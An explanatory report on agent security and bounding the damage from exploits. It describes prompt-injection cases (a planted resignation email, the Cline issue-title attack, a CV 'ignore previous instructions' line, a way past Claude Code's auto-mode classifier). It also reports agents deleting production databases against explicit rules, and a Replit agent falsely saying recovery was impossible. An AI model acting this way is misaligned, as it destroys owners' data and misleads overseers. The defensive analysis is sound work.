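# AI agents at low and high stakes: where the damage from an exploit is bounded, and where it is not

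## What makes the consequences of an exploit bounded

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot only writes text, so a person usually has to act on a bad answer before it does any harm. An agent works in a loop, in which the model checks the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The loop sometimes runs for hundreds of steps, and nobody has to review each one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, lists the usual parts of an agent as a large language model, external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine.

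An exploit, in the broad sense, is any way an agent comes to act against its owner's intent. The damage depends heavily on where the agent is running. If an agent wrecks a disposable test machine, its owner loses a few minutes, while the same mistake on a live payment system may cost millions. The question is what keeps the first loss small and whether anything similar could limit the second.

### Hijack and overreach

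A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, meant to make the agent serve someone else. A successful prompt injection is a hijack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal test of an agent that operates a web browser for its user. An attacking model planted an email in the user's inbox with directions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its directions and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

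Overreach is harmful action that an agent takes while pursuing its task, without any attacker involved. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that it tried to fix the problem with an access token that the company had intended for a narrow purpose but that carried broad powers. Techzine also reported that the company could not fully recover the data of the past few months, whereas Geo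 News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that the data was recovered two days later.

### Why hidden text works on a language model

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the hijacking of agents with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries cure this problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that it can never run the text.

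A language model has nothing equivalent. It receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Suppose a recruiter's system gives the model an instruction to score a CV against the job requirements, followed by the CV. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, that line becomes part of the same sequence, and nothing in the model marks it as data rather than an instruction. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only lower the risk with a language model.

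Developers reduce the risk of prompt injection by training models to give the owner's instructions priority and by marking outside content as data. OpenAI still expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, much as nobody has solved online scams. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Overreach would remain even if someone solved prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require reboots.

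An owner can try to make exploits rare, through better training and filters, or try to limit their damage. Limiting the damage requires something outside the model, such as a payment service that refuses transfers above a set amount, or a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. The consequences are bounded when such a control enforces a limit on the damage whatever the agent does. To find that limit, David C suggests imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. Instructions to the agent don't change the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities. Geo News reported that the PocketOS agent ran a destructive command the user had not requested, despite a rule against doing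 so.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Expected loss is the probability of an exploit times the damage it does. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, split the damage into two factors by adapting the formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would fail to recover and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, the three factors are the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches.

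Their probability term, the chance of at least one harmful action, is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps. Small chances add up over long tasks, so a chance of one in a thousand per step becomes 63 per cent over a thousand steps. Severity is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the share of harmful actions detected in time multiplied by the share of their damage that can be repaired. If the owner catches 90 per cent of harmful actions in time and can undo 90 per cent of the damage, ψ is 0.81 and 19 per cent of the harm remains.

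The probability is the least reliable factor. A bank can estimate it from decades of defaults, but an agent's owner faces attackers who change their methods once a defence works, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. Nagaraj and Lee add that the factors tend to rise together, so simply multiplying them gives too optimistic an estimate. They offer their own numbers only as illustrations.

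Worst-case loss avoids the problem because it contains no probability. It is the most damage an agent could do with its access before someone stops it:

worst-case loss = (largest loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it) + whatever spreads beyond the agent's reach

The part in brackets has a ceiling of its own, since an agent cannot directly destroy or give away more than it can reach.

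Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. The payment service rejects any refund above $50 and any refund after the 200th in a day. An employee checks the refunds once a day and can switch the agent off. An attacker with complete control of the agent can take at most $10,000 before the check, even by hijacking it ten times that day. If the owner instead gives the agent uncapped access to the account behind the refunds, which holds $20 million, the attacker can empty the account in a single transfer before the daily check, so the bound is $20 million.

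The two agents also differ in how reliably the model must resist hijacking. If a hijack succeeded on one day in a hundred, the capped agent would lose at most $100 a day on average. For the uncapped agent's average loss to be that low, hijacks could succeed on no more than one day in 200,000, or about once in 550 years, which is too rare for an owner to confirm by observation.

The $10,000 bound holds only if the payment service enforces the caps and the check happens. If nobody looks between Friday evening and Monday evening, the bound is $30,000. It also covers only money. An agent that can read every customer's address and send email could leak the addresses, and a refund cap would not prevent that. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between exposed customer records and dollars, which suggests that each kind of harm needs its own limit.

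### Four properties that set the bound

How much damage an exploit can do depends on what the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo its actions, how fast people notice errors, and whether the damage spreads to others.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines an agent's reach as what one mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs a new authorisation. Reach includes credentials, network routes and any service that will act on the agent's behalf, as well as the agent's stated permissions. The systems within reach matter too. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list three features of a deployment that influence how severe the outcome could be if an AI system escapes human control: how critical the connected systems are, the channels through which the AI can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take.

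Owners can badly misjudge how much an agent can reach. In December 2025 Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, set up an agent to sort bug reports. Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Its permissions looked narrow because it could read the company's code and write to the bug reports but could not change the code. However, Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent's workflow shared a temporary store of files with the nightly job that published new releases. An attacker who hijacked the agent could plant files there for the nightly job to load, and so get the publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026 someone used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised release.

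Narrowing an agent's reach can hinder its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, in which tight permissions left agents working from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes do large damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the designer's central difficulty as finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job.

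Whether an action can be undone often depends more on the system around it than on the action itself. Deleting a database does little damage if a recent backup is stored where the agent's credentials do not work. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call deleted both. Other harms cannot be undone in any system. Nobody can recall a leaked dataset, and some payments are final, although a company can cover lost money from its reserves. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, no budget for detection and repair brings the risk within an acceptable limit, so the only effective measure is to make the action impossible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the action before it takes effect, so the conclusion is weaker where a person reliably can.

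The formula measures detection time in hours, which is too coarse for some agents. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, too little time for any employee to step in. Hijacks can also look like ordinary work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs appear legitimate. Even after a problem is noticed, damage can continue until someone stops it. A security researcher reported Cline's flaw on 1 January 2026, but the company acted only when the researcher published it on 9 February. Staff then deleted the wrong credential, which left the exposed one working for another eight days. After the unauthorised release appeared, they took about eight hours to replace it.

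In those eight hours the damage spread to other people's computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The release installed an extra program that Rizwan describes as harmless, but the attacker could have sent a harmful one.

Spread is the hardest of the four to cap, particularly where several agents work together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for systems in which agents delegate to sub-agents. Each sub-agent receives no more authority than its parent has, plus a damage budget that the system reduces before every action. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can then do no more than its permissions and remaining budget allow. The guarantee limits authority, but harm can also spread through the information agents share. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant that answered requests, switched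 a desk lamp, and kept a memory linking one request to the next. A bad schedule entry got into the memory, and by the time an alert fired, it had already affected commands the system had yet to issue. This hardly matters with a lamp, but the same path would exist if the agents reading the shared memory could make payments.

An exploit can harm many owners even if their agents never interact. If thousands of companies build on the same model, one flaw in it exposes them all. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents does not reduce this shared risk. If ten thousand shops run identical refund agents, each correctly bounded at $10,000, one injection that works on all of them could cost the shops a total of $100 million in a day.

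### Autonomy and stakes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The essay describes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
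| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts for long stretches and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

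A developer can build an agent with the same model and tools at any of these levels, so autonomy is a design choice. It is also separate from stakes. For example, the essay describes an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision and whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has high autonomy but could do very little damage. According to the essay, Level 5 may be defensible in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

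The reverse case is an agent that prepares transfers from a $20 million account and waits for a treasurer to approve each one. Requiring a person to approve some or all actions before they take effect is called having a human in the loop. The agent is at level 4, below the calculator, but the stakes are far higher. How much safer the approval makes it depends on whether the treasurer reads the requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* discusses users who approve without looking, and notes that levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks when only a simple click separates them.

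High-stakes autonomy means letting an agent take severe or irreversible actions without prior human approval. The refund agent does not have this autonomy while its caps are in place, even if it runs at level 5, but it would if it could freely use the $20 million account.

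## How commercial agents are used now, and what limits the damage

Few of the agents that companies run today have high-stakes autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into service and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. In 68 per cent of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The teams made their agents reliable mainly by restricting what the agents could do, and most of their security came from the same restrictions.

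A company may run an agent in a disposable virtual machine, give it only tasks where failure would do little harm, or make it wait for a person's approval. Many products combine these measures, which limit damage in different ways.

### Three common settings

One company in the interviews runs an agent that maintains its infrastructure in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that can easily be deleted and recreated. The agent plans its own steps inside this sandbox, and its changes reach the live systems only after they pass automated checks. None of the other 19 teams gave an agent that much freedom.

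The sandbox limits the damage. As long as it holds, the agent cannot touch the live systems, and the team can throw away anything the agent ruins. The weak point is the checks, because a harmful change that passes them goes live.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for the AI company Anthropic, describes low-stakes automation at Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses. An agent works unsupervised to compile daily notes from the company's code, chat and task-tracking systems. If it makes a mistake, the notes are wrong, but someone can correct them, which is the main limit on the damage. Pan and colleagues describe a similar agent that investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers. It has read-only access, so it cannot make a fault worse.

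Read-only access does not protect secrets, however. In the survey, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. An attacker who hijacked a note-taking agent could leak such data if the agent could also send it outside the company. Whether a job is low-stakes therefore depends on the task, what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

Another team in the interviews has its agent recommend repairs to live systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. This approval step can shorten detection time, since a reviewer who spots a harmful action can stop it before it does damage.

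None of the three settings does much to limit spread, but many companies limit it by choosing who uses the agent. Fifty-two per cent of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, and several teams told Pan and colleagues that they deploy internally first because errors there do less harm.

### A test project with live data in reach

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying it in July 2025. Nine days into his project, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

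Replit apps at that time used a single database for both testing and live data, so nothing limited the damage an experiment could do to the live records. Lemkin had assumed that the development version of the app had its own database.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also told it not to proceed without human approval. None of these instructions changed the agent's access. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the data.

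The agent then told Lemkin that the platform could not restore the database. This was false, and he recovered the records, but he nearly missed the chance because he was relying on the agent for information about the platform. A backup limits the damage only if the owner knows about it and can restore it without the agent's help.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring old versions, and a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not carry them out. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a true freeze.

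According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy. If the agent adds or removes a table during development, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy of the production system, and waits for approval.

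This greatly limits what the agent can access, but the agent can still read live customer data in most apps, and a user who approves a flagged deletion without reading the warning can still lose a table. The separation also took time to reach every app. Under an older system, a copied app shared a database with the original. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after the SaaStr deletion. By then the PocketOS agent, also working in a test environment, had deleted another company's live data.

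### What the usage data show

Two deletions don't show how often agents are in a position to do this kind of damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

Anthropic's model, Claude, examined each call together with the instructions and conversation that came before it. It scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means a failure would have no consequences and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. It also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, based on how independently the agent seemed to be working. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

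| Type of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

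Most calls were low-risk. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This helps explain the low risk, because developers can test and review code before they release it.

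People were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

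These figures come from one provider, Anthropic, and its model Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic's staff checked some of the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. For instance, it does not know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

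A more serious weakness for judging damage is that Anthropic could not link the calls into whole tasks. If the 0.8 per cent of calls that were irreversible were scattered at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain deployments, but the data do not show which. A single call also may not show whether a backup exists.

The survey by Pan and colleagues counted deployed agents instead of calls. Respondents could name several fields, and 48 per cent of the agents served technology, 44 per cent finance and banking, and 42 per cent corporate services. Anthropic's sample counts calls, so coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls in one task, make up a large share of it. Agents in finance may be much more common than that sample suggests, even if each makes fewer calls.

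In both studies, people usually stayed closely involved in the work. In 16 of the 20 companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent filled in the steps. But the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and only 60 people answered the question about steps. Their data end in November 2025, and Anthropic's end in early 2026.

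Outsiders can rarely check the limits on a particular product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

### Fewer approvals in coding agents

At the time of Anthropic's February study, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so at least some of them were still watching.

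By August 2026 Anthropic had dropped approval prompts as the default in Claude Code. Vorwerck explains that in the new default, called auto mode, a classifier model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's internal tests, the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when reviewing by hand. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

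The worst-case loss depends on how long an agent runs before someone stops it, which can now be a whole night. The classifier makes a harmful action less likely, but it can miss one, so it doesn't cap the damage. The companies that Vorwerck interviewed limit it in other ways. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole folders. Gusto routes its agents' connections to other services through an intermediary that grants them only narrow permissions.

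Some engineers also go back to manual approval when a mistake could do serious damage. One at Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may well be more careful than most customers.

An independent study found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access, and were stricter about sensitive data, privileged accounts and destructive commands. They also considered the environment the agent was running in. But they often could not see clearly what the agent was doing, including how it used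 their data. Lemkin's mistake about the shared database shows how a sensible rule can fail when the user is wrong about what the agent can access.

Coding agents have taken on work closer to live systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Tests can catch a mistake in code before its release, but a mistake in a deployment may affect customers at once. The study excludes agents that run without a user in the session, which make up a substantial part of the product's use.

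### Personal agents with access to email and money

Meta and OpenAI both launched agents for the general public in September 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States, and the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, at first only on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it began opening Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in Europe.

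Both agents run on virtual machines in the cloud. This isolates them from other users' data and, unless the user connects a device, from the user's own computer. It does little to protect the accounts the user connects, which hold most of the value.

Meta therefore added other limits. *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them and asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Payments can go through a single-use card number, and some purchases come with free returns. When Muse reached Britain in November, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has saved a payment method.

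For purchases, approval offers a chance to catch a mistake beforehand, the single-use card prevents repeat charges, and a return may undo some of the loss. Email has fewer protections. The user can let Muse read messages without letting it send any. The main barrier to a leak is a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately on the same machine and must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse cannot bypass the Sentinel if the separation works as Meta describes, but the Sentinel could still mistakenly approve something unsafe.

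According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Meta lets Muse do some "low-risk" tasks without approval. Meta expects Muse to make mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones because of the safeguards. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed the launch after employees testing Muse found security flaws and safeguards that could be bypassed. Meta has since said that Muse meets the company's minimum safety threshold for release.

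OpenAI gives its personal agents, called Dots, fewer powers for work they start themselves than for work the user requests. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company as saying that a Dot doing unprompted research has only read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. This limits what the agent can do without relying on its judgement. On requested tasks, a Dot can do much more. It could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch, and iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* now puts the number of available plugins above 10,000. Subscribers to the $20 plan in the United States can also let it buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet.

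Built-in rules determine when a Dot must ask for approval during these tasks, and users can add their own. In its December announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI said Dots had become better at knowing when to check in, asking less often for permission the user had already given but still checking before important actions. This wording suggests that the model partly decides which actions are important and what the user has already permitted. If so, a hijack could influence those decisions too, and the approval step would be a weaker limit than one that a payment service enforces.

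The update also lets users watch what a Dot is doing and stop a task, so those who are watching can detect a problem sooner. OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address so people can forward messages to it or copy it into a conversation. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to that address, strangers will be able to send text directly to an agent that can act on its owner's accounts.

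## Three answers to how much agents may do alone

Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether anyone should give an agent this much access. Some would keep agents out of high-stakes work entirely. Others would allow any deployment in which the owner could tolerate the damage if an attacker took complete control of the agent. Anthropic thinks agents could gradually gain autonomy as evidence from real use accumulates. Guidance that six cyber security agencies published in May 2026 combines parts of all three positions.

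### Keeping agents out of high-stakes work

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, gives the strictest answer. In July 2026 it called agents "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains" and advised organisations not to use them in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, had hijacked popular coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI by planting instructions in code the agents were checking for security flaws.

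AI Now's argument starts from the fact that language models cannot separate instructions from data, which it regards as an inherent limit of the architecture that nobody can fix in the model. It expects that giving an agent less freedom would leave attackers fewer openings, but doubts that this would fully solve the problem. An owner could also have a person approve the agent's actions, but AI Now says that "human oversight is not enough", because people working under time pressure trust the machine too readily or tire of the prompts and click through them.

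Research on how models identify the source of a text supports the starting point. Developers put tags around each part of a model's input to show whether it came from the user or from the model itself. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on the style of the text than on the tags. According to Simon Willison's summary in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a page of his blog on software, attacks that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average. Success fell to 10 per cent when the researchers reworded them to remove that style. A model that relied on the tags would have treated both versions alike. The researchers expect developers to keep blocking attacks one at a time unless models learn to identify the source of each part properly. They thus leave open a fix that AI Now rules out for language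 models as currently designed.

AI Now recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if at least one of these is true:

- the agent can run arbitrary code;
- it has access to a security-critical environment, such as the machine it runs on, configuration files or remote services;
- its output goes to an automated system that does not clean the data it receives;
- someone uses its output to make decisions about security or safety.

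Most coding agents meet the first condition as soon as they read a package written by a stranger, even inside a disposable virtual machine. The last condition can also exclude agents with read-only access, such as the one that investigates faults in live software and reports to engineers. If hijacked, that agent could not change the system itself, but it could write a false report that leads an engineer to change it.

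An opponent could accept this argument and still object that an organisation without agents is not safe either. Phishing emails deceive employees, and human reviewers miss flaws in code that an agent might have found. Excluding an agent makes an organisation safer only if the agent would add more risk than it removes. That balance may differ between a power station's control room and the office where its engineers read security bulletins.

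Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reach a narrower conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people rises as users cede more control, and they rank systems by how much the model decides what a program does.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
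| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | When each function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How functions run, including the choice of tool and inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

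Mitchell and colleagues then went through 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and asked how the benefits and risks to each change as the model takes over more decisions. Some values, such as efficiency, can gain as well as lose. For privacy, safety and security, they found the growing risk outweighs the benefits. Security changes most in the last row of the table, where the agent writes its own code and can create breaches its developers did not foresee. In all the other rows, the developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties.

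Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and harm. Some researchers hope that an AI with human-level general abilities would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and expect it to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

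Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control in which people can check the computers against independent evidence, as the staff did. Jason Lemkin, whose agent deleted his database, relied on the agent itself to tell him whether he could restore it.

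The ranking comes from surveys, case studies and news reports, so it orders the risks but doesn't measure them. It also ranks agents by how much control they have rather than by what is at stake. A coding agent in a disposable virtual machine falls in the last row, while an agent whose only tool transfers money from a $20 million account belongs one row higher, though it could do far more damage. The written definition partly avoids this problem by reserving "fully autonomous" for systems that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A sandbox the agent cannot escape is such a constraint, so on this reading Mitchell and colleagues would permit much of what AI Now advises against.

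### Allowing whatever the owner can bound

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, shares AI Now's starting point but reaches a far more permissive conclusion. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to users of Anthropic's coding agent, Willison (2025) told his audience to assume that anyone who can get text in front of an agent fully controls what it does next. Under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, the owner can let the agent do anything whose worst-case loss is tolerable.

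Within such limits, Willison wants agents to have a great deal of freedom. He described asking Claude Code to get a newly released text-recognition model working on a type of computer that its software did not readily support. He gave the agent a fresh container, which is a lightweight sandbox, and turned off the approval prompts. The agent needed 40 minutes and three more instructions, and he had breakfast while it worked. Running an agent without approval prompts felt to him like using "a completely different product". He also prefers sandboxes on someone else's computer, because then a hijacked agent can only damage a machine he does not own.

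Stolen data is harder to contain than damaged files. Willison coined another term, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can pick up an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Cutting off outside communication prevents the theft even if an attacker hijacks the agent, though he concedes that controlling an agent's network connections is much harder than controlling its files. In *136 posts tagged “claude-code”*, Willison announced three sandbox servers in November 2026. They limit which hosts an agent's code can contact and keep passwords away from the agent.

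Willison does not accept AI models that screen for attacks as a substitute, because their behaviour varies from one run to the next and some attacks will get through. He acknowledges that models have become much harder to hijack. In June 2026 he wrote about a public challenge in which people tried some 6,000 times by email to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and failed every time. He still advised against any live system in which a hijack could cause irreversible damage.

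The statistics support his view. Even if future attacks were no better than those emails, 6,000 failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

In August Anthropic reported that none of 720 test attacks had succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a particular program before running the package's tests, and that program steals data.

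Nineteen days later Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80 per cent of the time. The agent ran a booby-trapped file without noticing. The attack used no hidden instructions, so it does not contradict Anthropic's test result. It does illustrate an advantage of planning for the worst, because a sandbox with no secrets in it limits the damage from both kinds of attack, including one that nobody had thought to test.

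But an owner can get the limits wrong. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet domains. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor noticed that the approved domains included Anthropic's own. A hijacked agent could therefore upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could collect them.

Containment also helps less when the dangerous action is the one the owner wants. A sandbox does not help with an agent whose job is to pay suppliers. The owner has to cap the payments or keep the power to make them. Willison faced a small version of this problem in December 2025, when he let an agent in his browser search his account at Cloudflare, an internet services company, for a setting he could not find. The agent needed access to the live account, so he watched it "like a hawk".

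### Widening autonomy as results allow

Anthropic argues in its February 2026 study that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

Part of the evidence is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, smoothly and without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the whole explanation, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. If so, the existing models could have done more all along. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from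 5.4 to 3.3.

An outside estimate is consistent with this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own figures, because METR used tests without real consequences and measured a task's difficulty by how long people need for it, while Anthropic measured how long its agent ran.

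These results are good evidence that users could hand over more programming work, but much weaker evidence about high-stakes work. A success rate of 50 per cent can be useful for code that someone will test and may throw away, but it would be ruinous for payments. None of the measurements includes an attacker, and an agent that rarely needs help with its task may still be easy to hijack. The trend was also less steady than it first looked, since the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to check. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort, so trust could grow more slowly.

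In the study, Anthropic recommends against rules that would make a person approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather focus on whether people can see what an agent is doing and step in when it matters. It also argues that developers need to watch agents in real use, because much of what it found about how users and agents behave could not have come from tests before release. This is the best reason to expand autonomy in stages, since a company that never lets an agent do slightly more learns little about whether it could.

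Anthropic also counts the agent's own caution as a form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such pauses can prevent overreach when the agent is unsure, but they put no limit on the damage, because an agent that is hijacked or confidently wrong may never ask.

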